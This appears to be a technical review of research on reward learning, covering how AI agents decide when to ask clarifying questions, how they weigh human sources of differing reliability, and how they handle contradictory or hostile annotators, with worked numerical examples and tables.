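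Suppose the model asks which year the user means, and her reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 60%. The log of that sixfold increase is about 1.8, so the reward for the question is about 0.54 points. If the model asks for "more context" and she repeats her request, the probability barely changes and the reward is close to zero. If the frozen model's probabilities are accurate, the uncapped difference in log probability equals, on average, the information gain that other agents use to choose questions. CIGAsk measures it after the user replies, using a correct answer that is available only in training.

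The numbers in step 4 favour asking. Because training compares attempts at the same question, only the difference between asking and not asking counts. That difference is 0.6 points in favour of asking when the question is ambiguous, and 0.3 points against it when the question is clear. Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn to see what it contributed:

| Rewards besides answer quality | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
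|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Only for asking at the right time | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Only for useful replies | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

The reward for timing produces most of the asking, and the reward for useful replies makes the questions more productive. The full method still asks many unnecessary questions. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the model asks for clarification on 87% of those and 26% of the rest, roughly three in five of its clarifying questions are about requests that were already clear.

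The training also requires someone to label each question as ambiguous or clear. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, avoid such labels. They trained a separate small model, the clarifier, to watch an agent handle customer requests for a simulated shop and airline. The clarifier reads the result of each tool call and decides whether to ask the customer a question. Its reward is the change in the log-probability of the customer's true goal, averaged over word fragments. The reward is zero if the clarifier stays silent, and tends to be negative if it asks an unnecessary question, because the question adds distracting text.

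Deng and colleagues also made the simulated customer reveal details only in response to specific, relevant questions. If the customer had been more forthcoming, the clarifier could have earned high rewards by asking generic questions.

The trained clarifier raised average success across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking 1.2 questions per task. A larger clarifier without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered success, to 23.0%. The improvement is modest, and the airline test had only 50 tasks, so the average gain there was fewer than three tasks per agent. Missing information wasn't the main obstacle. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague requests and on only 18.0% when it had the customer's complete goal from the start. With the clarifier it succeeded on 17.8%, nearly as many as with the complete goal.

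The two studies got different results when they used the model in training as the scorer. When Li and colleagues had it score its own questions, instead of using a frozen copy, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous questions and its answer score fell to 0.607. Deng and colleagues reported stable progress. The studies used different tasks and training algorithms, so it isn't clear what explains the discrepancy. Deng and colleagues' design has a more basic problem with irreversible actions, because the clarifier asks questions only after a tool call. If that call deleted the folder, the question comes too late.

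Developers who can't retrain a model can try a better prompt. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent write down two numbers before each action, one for how incomplete the request seems and one for how confident it is that the action will help. If the first number is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask. A single confidence score isn't enough to decide when to ask, because it can be low when the request is clear but the task is difficult.

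Matsnev tested the prompt with five models, including GPT-5.1, on shopping and household tasks, half of which were deliberately incomplete. He scored them by F1, which combines the share of incomplete requests the agent caught with the share of its questions that were necessary. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 73% higher than with a prompt that asked for a single confidence score. The average success rate across all his benchmarks fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%, apparently because the agents spent their reasoning on whether the request was complete.

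The absolute scores are less impressive. When half the requests are incomplete, an agent that always asks gets an F1 of 0.67. Matsnev's agents averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks. With the same prompt, GPT-5.1 caught 48% of incomplete household requests but only 11% of incomplete shopping requests, so a developer can't assume a threshold chosen for one kind of task will work for another.

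CIGAsk has undergone more demanding tests of *when* to ask, but only on questions about text and tables, with models of up to 9 billion parameters and a cooperative simulated user. Li and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how it would handle noisy replies from real people. If every reply in training is accurate, the training doesn't teach the model when to doubt one.

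## How should answers be weighed when some sources are known to be more reliable?

An agent that knows how reliable its sources are should give each one its own reliability coefficient β and weigh their answers using Bayes' rule. Suppose the stakes are equal again, and the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the user needs the old folder. Under the choice formula, each "keep" multiplies the odds that she needs it by e^β, and each "delete" divides them by e^β. The user (β = 2) says "keep", and two colleagues (β = 0.5 each) say "delete".

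| β the agent uses | Belief in "needed" | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Each source's own | 54% | Keeps the folder |
| 1 for everyone | 14% | Deletes it |

A majority vote would also delete the folder. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023) that almost all deployed systems resemble the second row, because they treat their annotators as one person with one level of noise. In the studies the paper cites, annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

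Several weak sources are usually a poor substitute for a strong one. If four colleagues with β = 0.5 all gave the same answer, together they would carry as much weight as the user. But each is right only 62% of the time, so if they err independently, all four agree only about 17% of the time. On average, their four answers together give the agent less than half as much information as the user's single answer.

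### When a less reliable teacher is more informative

Barnett and colleagues found that a teacher, their word for a person who answers comparisons, can be more informative if she sometimes makes mistakes, so a higher β isn't always better. Suppose the agent knows that option A beats option B, but not whether the gap is 0.5 points or 3. A perfect teacher picks A in both cases, so the agent learns nothing about the size of the gap from her answer. A teacher with β = 1 picks B 38% of the time if the gap is 0.5, and 5% of the time if it is 3. She is about 8 times as likely to pick B if the gap is 0.5, so if the agent thought the two gaps equally likely, seeing her pick B once makes it 89% sure that the gap is 0.5.

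To make trade-offs, an agent needs to know how much more the user values one thing than another. If a folder has a 10% chance of holding client files, the agent can't decide whether to delete it just from knowing that the user values client files more than free space.

Mistakes are informative only if the agent knows the teacher's β, since otherwise it can't tell whether she was careless or the options were close in value. Mistakes must also become more common as the options get closer in value. If she answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a "B" favours the small gap by only 4 to 1. If all her mistakes are slips of the finger, a "B" favours neither gap.

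For each teacher, the agent calculates how far its belief would be from the truth after hearing that teacher's answer, averaged over the possible answers and rewards. It then asks the teacher for whom this average error is lowest. A reliable teacher is best when the agent doesn't yet know which option is better, and a less reliable one is best when it knows which is better but not by how much.

Barnett and colleagues tested this on simulated restaurant recommendations. The agent had to learn how much people care about cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food. It had 21 teachers, with β spaced evenly from 0 to 4, and asked 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants. Its belief became more accurate than if it had picked teachers at random, always asked the most reliable one, or always asked the one with β = 1. It tended to ask reliable teachers first and less reliable ones later. The teachers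 were programs that made mistakes exactly as the formula predicts, so the experiment doesn't show that people's mistakes are this informative.

Barnett and colleagues also proved that with enough random questions, the agent's belief converges on the true reward function. Each teacher's β must be known, positive and finite, and the agent must initially assign the true reward function some probability. Under these conditions, each answer adds, on average, some evidence against every wrong candidate, and the total grows without limit. Answers from a teacher with β = 0 add no evidence. If β is infinite, the answers can't rule out a wrong candidate that ranks all the options correctly.

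### Teachers who charge different fees

The restaurant agent only had to learn, and it could ask any teacher for free. Freedman and colleagues added a task and teacher fees in a model they call the *Hidden Utility Bandit*. As in Jeon and Van Roy's problem, the agent plays slot machines and sees which items they produce but not how much the items are worth. Instead of playing, it can pay one of several teachers, each with a known β and a fee, to compare two random items. It tries to maximise its earnings minus fees, with earlier earnings counting for more.

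In the main example, a program recommends AI conferences to a student and can ask professors which papers are relevant to her. Applied papers are worth 8 points, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% applied papers and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20% applied papers and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applied papers were worth 6 instead, the second conference would be better, by 5.2 to 5.0. The program therefore has to learn how much more applied papers are worth than benchmark papers, not just that they are worth more.

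Their algorithm, *Active Teacher Selection* (ATS), repeats three steps:

1. Draw possible worlds from the current belief about item values and machines.
2. Simulate what might follow from playing each machine or asking each teacher.
3. Take the action with the best average result, then update the belief.

With unlimited simulation, ATS approaches the best possible policy. Freedman and colleagues compared it with agents that explore for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then commit to one conference, much as RLHF collects its data before training. Over 1,000 steps on 20 versions of the problem, ATS earned the most reward and estimated the papers' values most accurately, and it asked less often at the start.

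This comparison overstates ATS's advantage. The other agents estimated values only from the answers of a professor with β = 0.01, who is right about 52% of the time even when two types of paper differ by 7 points. A fairer comparison is with a version of ATS that could decide when to ask but not whom. That version earned less than the full ATS and usually failed to find the best conference. Even in this comparison, choosing whom to ask mattered more than it would in most groups of annotators, because two of the three professors were nearly useless.

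In a second example, the teachers were COVID-19 tests and the machines were vaccines. A symptom survey cost $1.20 (β = 0.36), an antigen test $42 (β = 1.32), and a laboratory PCR test $62 (β = 2.54). ATS identified the best vaccine with few tests. An agent that never tested earned slightly more because it paid no fees, but it didn't learn which vaccine was best. Freedman and colleagues still judge ATS the better method, because a vaccine trial is also supposed to find the best vaccine.

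ATS only works on problems small enough for the agent to track its beliefs over a table of possible values, which rules out neural reward models for now. It also gives each teacher a single β, although a colleague may know much more about one project than another. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, in which case the agent would rarely ask some groups.

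### Human or AI raters

Developers of language models often choose between a paid person and a cheaper AI model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program can tell which to believe on each question. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The groups alone were right on 12.7% of questions and Sonnet alone on 15.5%, so a program that always picked the right source when only one was right would score 78.0%.

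None of the selection methods came close. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, chosen in hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone. A single β per source doesn't help here, because the two sources are about equally reliable overall. Choosing between them requires knowing which is reliable on the particular question, and confidence is a weak guide to that. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, and agreement among the human raters was higher for the right one 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

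People were less useful as a second source when they saw the AI's suggestions first. Their accuracy on questions Sonnet got wrong was 20.6% when they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, compared with 36.7% without help. On questions Sonnet got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the suggestions. The comparison doesn't establish cause, but the pattern was similar with another form of assistance from Google's Gemini. Multiplying the likelihoods of two answers assumes that the sources err independently, so an agent that combined Sonnet's answers with those of assisted raters this way would count some of Sonnet's mistakes twice. Shi and colleagues chose questions that are hard for AI models, so people would probably have less to add on easier ones.

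Paying for human judgement on only some questions also raises the issue of whose judgement to buy. AI models predict some people's preferences better than others'. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, score each comparison by roughly

expected error of the AI's label × priority of the person × (U + ε)^(ρ − 1)

where U measures how accurately the labels so far represent that person, and ε is a small constant. To estimate the AI's error, they compare its prediction with those of three other models. The developer sets the priorities and chooses ρ. A value below 1 directs more human labels to people whom the AI represents badly.

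With human labels for 20% of comparisons, this method closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average accuracy between a model trained only on AI labels and one trained only on true labels. Choosing the comparisons about which the AI was least certain closed 40% to 49%. In absolute terms, the method improved on the best alternative by less than a percentage point. The priorities had a larger effect on who got the labels. With ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people gave them more than a third of the human labels.

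The "people" were fictional profiles with synthetic preferences, and the method treats every human label as correct. This assumption is more reasonable for someone's own tastes than for the questions Shi and colleagues used, which the human groups got wrong more than a third of the time.

### A written reward is evidence too

A designer who writes down a reward function is also a fallible source. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that an agent should treat the written function as evidence of what she wants, and only for the situations she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write a function if it leads to good behaviour in her test environment:

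P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour it produces in the test environment)

Here β measures how good she is at designing rewards. In one of the paper's approximations, the agent acts as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour.

Suppose the user gives the agent one point per gigabyte freed and deducts ten for deleting anything opened this year. She tries the rule on a drive with no client archives, and it works. A rule that also protected client archives would have had the same result, so the test gives the agent no reason to prefer either rule. When the agent finds a client archive on the shared drive, it should be unsure what deleting that archive is worth.

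Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world where a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer's map had no lava, so her reward function didn't penalise it. On new maps, a robot that took the function literally sometimes drove through lava. A robot that used inverse reward design, and chose the route with the best worst-case reward across the plausible reward functions, largely avoided it. In a harder version, the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It still avoided lava well when the designer had defined the reward on those readings, but less well when she had defined it on the output of a terrain classifier.

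The robot needs to plan for the worst case, because maximising the average of the plausible rewards would ignore its uncertainty. But worst-case planning also makes it avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will make better use of the uncertainty.

The same idea makes reward functions easier to write. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate reward function for each of several environments, then multiplied the likelihoods to infer one common reward. Across a grid world and a robot-arm task, this took 51% less time on average than writing one function for all the environments at once, and the shortfall from ideal behaviour was 70% smaller. The separate functions could differ quite a lot without conflicting,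 because each was evidence only about its own environment.

### When the sources contradict each other

Multiplying likelihoods goes wrong when the agent's model of a source is wrong. Suppose the user says she needs the old folder, but she has deleted every similar folder. Perhaps she was being polite to the colleague who made it, or perhaps she deletes things in a hurry and regrets it. The agent models neither possibility, and it starts with three equally likely candidates:

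| What she wants | Likelihood of her words | Likelihood of her past deletions | Product | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the folder | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 16% |
| Delete it | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 16% |
| Move it to a colleague's drive | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 69% |

The agent now favours an option that neither source supports, because each source nearly rules out the other's choice. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that such a conflict shows at least one of the models to be confidently wrong. The agent should therefore retreat to a broader belief. They want that belief to have four properties:

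1. **It allows for separate errors.** One source may be right about client files and the other about free space, so the belief should include every mixture of their individual weights.
2. **It includes intermediate trade-offs.** Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest. Her assistant should consider that she might want one in between, and ask.
3. **It stays informative.** Where the sources recommend the same behaviour, the agent should mostly follow it.
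4. **It is balanced.** Each source's preferred behaviour should be about equally probable, even if one source uses larger numbers.

*Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD) starts with the two reward functions the agent has learned from its sources. It picks a random proportion, say 30%, and simulates a set of runs in which 30% follow the first reward function and the rest follow the second. It then finds the single reward function that best explains the whole set, as if one person had produced it. Repeating this with different proportions gives a spread of reward functions.

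Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that each of these leads to average behaviour somewhere between the two originals. Following any of them is therefore never worse, by the true reward, than following the worse of the two sources. If both sources are badly wrong, that guarantee is worth little. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates runs from every mixture of the two sources' weights:

| Property | Adding the two rewards | Multiplying likelihoods, assuming bell-curve errors | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
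|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for separate errors | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Includes intermediate trade-offs | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stays informative | Partly | No | Yes | Weakly |
| Is balanced | No | No | Yes | Yes |

No method fully has all four, because caution and usefulness conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate this with a kitchen where a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough for either cake or toast. One source strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. MIRD makes the dough, since both sources would start that way. MIRD-IF leaves the flour alone, in case both strong preferences are mistakes and the person wants pasta. The right choice depends on how wrong the sources are, which the robot doesn't know. The experiments used only this toy kitchen and didn't test how well either method helps an agent choose its next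 question.

### How accurate must the model of the human be?

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters how far small errors in the model can distort the learned reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports both discouraging and encouraging results for agents that watch a person act and pick the reward function that makes her actions most likely.

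In tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering, a small error in the agent's model of a person can lead to a large error in the reward it infers. For any set of observations, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the model in every situation, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. Her behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions the agent happened to observe. Real people are unlikely to differ from the model in this way.

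The encouraging result assumes that the likelihood of each action has a single, sufficiently sharp peak as the reward function varies. In that case,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between real and assumed behaviour

where c measures the sharpness of the peak, and the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If a better model halves the gap, the limit on the error halves too. The assumption fails in some simple navigation problems, and Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the limit there could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

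Their experiments support the encouraging result. In grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident or still learning, and small errors in the agent's model of a person led to small errors in the reward it inferred. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The agent's estimate of the reward improved as its model came closer to how these people played. But the agent had to learn only one number, the position of the landing pad, so there were few ways for its estimate to go wrong.

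Larger errors about how a person chooses do more damage. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that wrongly assuming the standard noisy-choice model hurt reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may settle for a small reward nearby because she doesn't see a large one further off. An agent that assumes she saw both will conclude that they are worth about the same to her.

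When an agent learns from comparisons, a wrong β distorts its estimate of every gap in value between options. If the true gap is 3 and the teacher's β is 0.5, she picks the worse option 18% of the time. An agent that thinks her β is 1 will settle on a gap of 1.5, and asking her more questions won't correct the error. If she is its only source, all the gaps shrink by the same factor, so the agent still ranks its plans correctly. But if it asks her about client files and a colleague about free space, and is right about his β, it will give the files half the weight they should have relative to the space, and may delete folders she would have kept.

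## Can an agent work out which sources to trust?

An agent can often tell which of its sources agree with one another, but it can't tell which group is right from their answers alone. Suppose the user is away, and three colleagues, Ana, Ben and Carl, have each told the agent which of several hundred folders to keep and which to delete. The agent doesn't know the right answer for any folder. It sees that Ana and Ben agree on 82% of the folders, while Carl agrees with each of them on only 26%.

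If the three make their mistakes independently, the agent can work out how often each is right. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they are right with probabilities p and q,

2 × rate of agreement − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

Two solutions predict the same rates of agreement. Either Ana and Ben are right 90% of the time and Carl 20%, or Ana and Ben are right 10% of the time and Carl 80%. An agent that believes the first will keep the folders it would delete if it believed the second.

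### Fitting the reward and the reliabilities together

The same idea works with the noisy-choice formula. The agent starts with a guess about each source's β. It finds the rewards that best explain everyone's answers given those βs, then finds the β that best explains each source's answers given those rewards, and repeats. If the options always differ by one point of reward, a source who picks the better option eight times in ten gets a β of ln(8/2), or about 1.4. One who picks it five times in ten gets 0, and one who picks it twice in ten gets −1.4. In the next round, the agent gives more weight to sources who agreed with its estimate of the reward and reverses the answers of those who consistently disagreed.

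Statisticians have estimated annotators' error rates without an answer key since Dawid and Skene's work in 1979. Crowd-BT, a 2013 model by Chen and colleagues, applied the idea to pairwise comparisons. It assumed that each worker reverses an ordinary noisy answer with some fixed probability, and it needed questions with known answers to set the starting reliabilities. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) instead multiplies the reward gap by a coefficient for each person, which can be negative. With 20 sources, the program adjusts 20 coefficients instead of searching through about a million ways to divide the sources into honest and hostile. The proof that this method finds the right answer requires a starting guess that is already close.

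In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) work without an answer key, which they say is often unavailable and costly to use. Each round of their algorithm fits the data at least as well as the one before. They prove that the algorithm settles at a point where small changes no longer improve the fit, though this may not be the best fit overall. They report that it remains accurate even when many workers are careless or hostile.

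### Trust, ignore or reverse

These methods score a fixed list of items. An agent that learns a task also needs to score attempts nobody has judged, and its estimate of the reward affects which attempts it makes next. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, extended joint estimation to this case with a method called TriTrust-PBRL. It trains one neural reward model on everyone's comparisons, along with a β for each source, which the paper writes as α and calls trust. Training minimises the loss

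L = −Σ log σ(βₖ × (R(chosen) − R(rejected)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the sum runs over all the answers, and k is the source who gave each one. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the answers people actually gave.

Let d be the current reward of the option a source chose minus that of the option they rejected. Each answer then pushes that source's β in proportion to

d × (1 − σ(βₖ × d))

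The factor in brackets measures how unexpected the answer was. If the options differ by one point, the average push depends on how often the source agrees with the current reward:

| Source | Agrees with the current reward | Average push when β = 0 | Average push when β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | +0.40 | +0.17 |
| Random | 50% | 0 | −0.23 |
| Hostile | 10% | −0.40 | −0.63 |

A reliable source's β rises. A random source's answers don't, on average, push its β away from zero, and if it drifts upwards, the unexpected answers bring it back down. A hostile source's β falls below zero, and the reward model then learns from the reverse of what that source says.

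The table applies only if the current reward is right. If the learned reward is backwards, the same pushes make the reliable sources' βs negative. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start the reward model at zero for every option, with equal trust in every source, so that the first update gives all sources nearly equal weight. They also rescale the βs so that the largest has size 1, and reduce the weight of sources whose β is close to zero. In a test with two reliable sources, two random ones and one hostile one, a simulated walking robot scored about 950 with all of these measures, but levelled off at about 550 without the reduced weights.

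### Why more answers cannot settle the sign

The probability of an answer depends only on the product of β and the reward gap. Reversing both leaves that product unchanged:

βₖ × (R(A) − R(B)) = (−βₖ) × ((−R(A)) − (−R(B)))

A model that flips the sign of the reward and of every β therefore gives each possible answer the same probability as the original model does, so no number of further comparisons can rule it out. An agent that acts on the reversed reward will try to do what people want least.

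Hosseini and colleagues prove that this is the only serious ambiguity if two conditions hold:

1. A chain of compared pairs connects every option to every other, using only sources whose β isn't zero.
2. A chain also connects those sources, in which each neighbouring pair of sources has judged at least one comparison in common, between options with different rewards.

Any two solutions that give the same probabilities to all the observed comparisons are then related by

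R′ = aR + b and β′ₖ = βₖ/a

for some numbers a and b, where a isn't zero. Adding b changes no decision, and a positive a only changes the units. Fixing the size of the largest β at 1 leaves two possibilities, a = 1 and a = −1.

One source's answers determine the reward gaps up to a multiplier, and a shared comparison forces two sources to have the same multiplier. If Ana judged only client files and Ben judged only videos, their answers wouldn't prevent an agent from trusting Ana and reversing Ben's judgments. The TriTrust-PBRL experiments used separate comparisons for each source, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Learning from one source still changes the shared reward model's scores for options that only other sources have judged, but there is no guarantee that this is enough.

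### What happened in the experiments

Hosseini and colleagues first tested the method without a robot, on 500 made-up attempts whose true rewards they knew. Each of four simulated sources compared 256 pairs. A run counted as a success if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one. The table gives the success rate over 200 runs for the stabilised method, which starts at zero, and for a version that starts with large random rewards:

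| Sources | Start at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 0% | 62.5% |

The stabilised method follows the majority of sources, even when most are hostile. With a large random start, the model ranks some options above others before it receives any answers, and it then gives more weight to sources that agree with that ranking. This accounts for many failures, but a random initial ranking should point the right way about half the time, so it doesn't explain why the success rate fell as low as 18%. With a moderate random start, about what an ordinary neural network would have, the method still succeeded at least 92% of the time when reliable sources outnumbered hostile ones.

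A larger test covered all 66 possible mixtures of ten reliable, hostile and random sources. The stabilised method found the right reward about 99% of the time when reliable sources outnumbered hostile ones, and did about as well as chance when the numbers were equal. Random sources made little difference, because their answers don't favour either side. The method can therefore work even when most sources are unreliable, as long as there are more reliable sources than hostile ones.

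A source that was only sometimes hostile was harder to handle. If one of the four reversed its answers half the time, its β settled near zero, and if it reversed them a quarter of the time, its β ended up slightly positive. Someone who is honest about most folders but lies about the few he cares about might therefore keep the agent's trust.

The method also improved the behaviour of simulated robots when one source in four was hostile. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, which treats all answers alike, almost never succeeded. RIME, which filters out suspicious answers one at a time, succeeded roughly half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best alternative scored 570. The differences were smaller when the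 fourth source was random instead of hostile.

A hostile source could be more useful than a random one. With two reliable and two random sources, a walking robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons when the fifth source was hostile and 263 when it was random. The advantage appeared in three of four such pairings and had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

In the robot tasks, all the sources were programs with a β of exactly 1, 0 or −1, which suits a method that gives each source a single fixed β. RIME was also used outside its intended purpose, since it was designed to handle occasional mistakes, not a source that reverses every answer.

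### Is it a mistake or a preference?

The sign ambiguity is a small case of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as the output of a *planner*, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes all her biases. Even if the agent knows exactly what she would do in every situation, every possible reward function fits her behaviour, because some planner would turn it into those actions. Whatever the agent does, it can't rule out a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

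Suppose the user deletes every old folder. She may value the space and plan sensibly, she may have no preference and delete folders out of habit, or she may want to keep them all and choose wrongly every time. Asking her which is true doesn't avoid the problem, because her answers are behaviour too.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. "She wants exactly what she does" needs hardly any description beyond the behaviour itself, while a sensible account has to specify how strong each of her biases is. Their case that the sensible account is more complicated is informal and open to doubt, because a very complicated account of human psychology can still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour. Similar reasoning would also suggest that physicists can't separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting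 conditions, since a "law" that lists everything that ever happened fits the evidence too.

That objection doesn't rule out the reversed explanation. A program that picks the lowest-scoring action is about as short as one that picks the highest, so favoring the simpler explanation doesn't distinguish a person who pursues her goals from one who has the opposite goals and always picks the worst action for them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way of pursuing one. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what somebody else wants. The noisy-choice formula is a strong normative assumption. It reduces the planner to one number per source, which is why joint estimation leaves only the sign undetermined.

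Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how little an agent can get away with assuming. They simulated people who walked through small mazes while noisy, short-sighted, overconfident or otherwise biased, and trained a neural network to learn how those people planned. The agent then acted on the rewards it had inferred:

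| What the agent assumed or knew | Share of the possible reward it earned |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how well people plan | 2.6% |
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| People follow the noisy-choice formula | 79.7% |
| People plan almost perfectly, adjusted to fit the data | 86.4% |
| The true rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 mazes | 89.5% |

The agent that assumed nothing predicted people's moves best. When simulated people planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of their moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the agent that started by assuming near-perfect planning. An agent can therefore predict someone's actions well and still learn almost nothing about what she wants.

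These results support a modest reply to Armstrong and Mindermann: a rough assumption helps a lot when data corrects it. But the neural network planned imperfectly, which lowered its score considerably. When people planned perfectly and the agent knew it, an exact planning program scored 98%, about ten points more than the network. The same program scored about 9% when people were noisy and the agent assumed they weren't.

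Later theoretical results are less encouraging. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that three standard models of how people choose can each leave the reward too ambiguous to guarantee good behaviour in a new environment. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning what suits her. If the agent assumes only that her average shortfall shrinks over time, it can infer which action she prefers in each situation, but not anything general about how she ranks the others. If it instead assumes that her choices follow the noisy-choice formula, it can limit the error in its estimate of the whole reward function. But that formula also assumes that she can judge the value of every action perfectly, which a learner can't.

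### Relying on a majority

An agent can determine the sign by assuming that reliable sources outnumber hostile ones. This assumption is plausible when a developer recruits many people separately and few have a reason to lie. It also lets the agent start without an answer key, as the stabilised method does.

TriTrust-PBRL probably depends on the majority of answers rather than the majority of people. Its loss averages over comparisons, so a hostile source who answers twice as often should have about twice the influence on the first update. The experiments didn't test this, because each source answered equally often.

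Honest people can also form a wrong majority. If most of the team believes the old project is over, and one colleague knows the client is coming back, the agent will judge her to be hostile. Asking more people from the same team would strengthen that impression. The problem is hardest to avoid on difficult questions like those in the study by Shi and colleagues, where honest groups were often wrong.

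### Using a few trusted labels

Another way is to get the right answers to a few questions from someone the agent has good reason to believe. Hosseini and colleagues leave this for future work, but choosing between two opposite solutions can take very little evidence. Suppose the user, back from holiday, confirms that the agent should keep a folder that Ana and Ben had labelled "keep" and Carl had labelled "delete". If Ana and Ben are usually right and Carl is usually wrong, the probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.648. Under the reversed solution, it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.002. If the agent had considered the two solutions equally likely, this single trusted label would make the first 324 times as likely as the second.

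The calculation assumes that each colleague is equally reliable about every folder. If Carl is hostile about his own projects and honest about everything else, the agent needs trusted labels for both kinds of folder. More generally, the more a source's reliability varies, the more trusted labels the agent needs.

A developer then has to decide how much to spend on them. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this with language models that are now several generations old. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model first on cheap labels from a much smaller model, then on correct ones. A correct label cost a notional dollar and a cheap one ten cents. Averaged over three tests of common-sense reasoning, the best combinations were:

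| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best on a small budget, but a mixture of cheap and correct labels did better as the budget grew, until there was enough money to buy only correct ones. At $257, nine in ten labels were cheap, but the correct ones still took roughly half the money. Using the correct labels for the examples the model was least sure about raised accuracy to 79%, though the difference was within the margin of error. More capable models needed fewer correct labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a test of general knowledge with only ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepted.

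These questions had right answers, and the cheap labels were mostly correct. The results therefore show how trusted labels improve on labels that contain honest mistakes. They don't show how many trusted labels an agent needs to detect a source whose answers are reversed.

Trusted labels also have to resemble the decisions the agent will face. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on correct preference labels and used them to label data for larger ones. They then tested the larger models on other preference datasets about the same quality (helpfulness or harmlessness) but with different prompts and annotators. Despite the title, the larger models usually kept their lead over the small ones. With ordinary training, they were more accurate in 22 of 24 tests.

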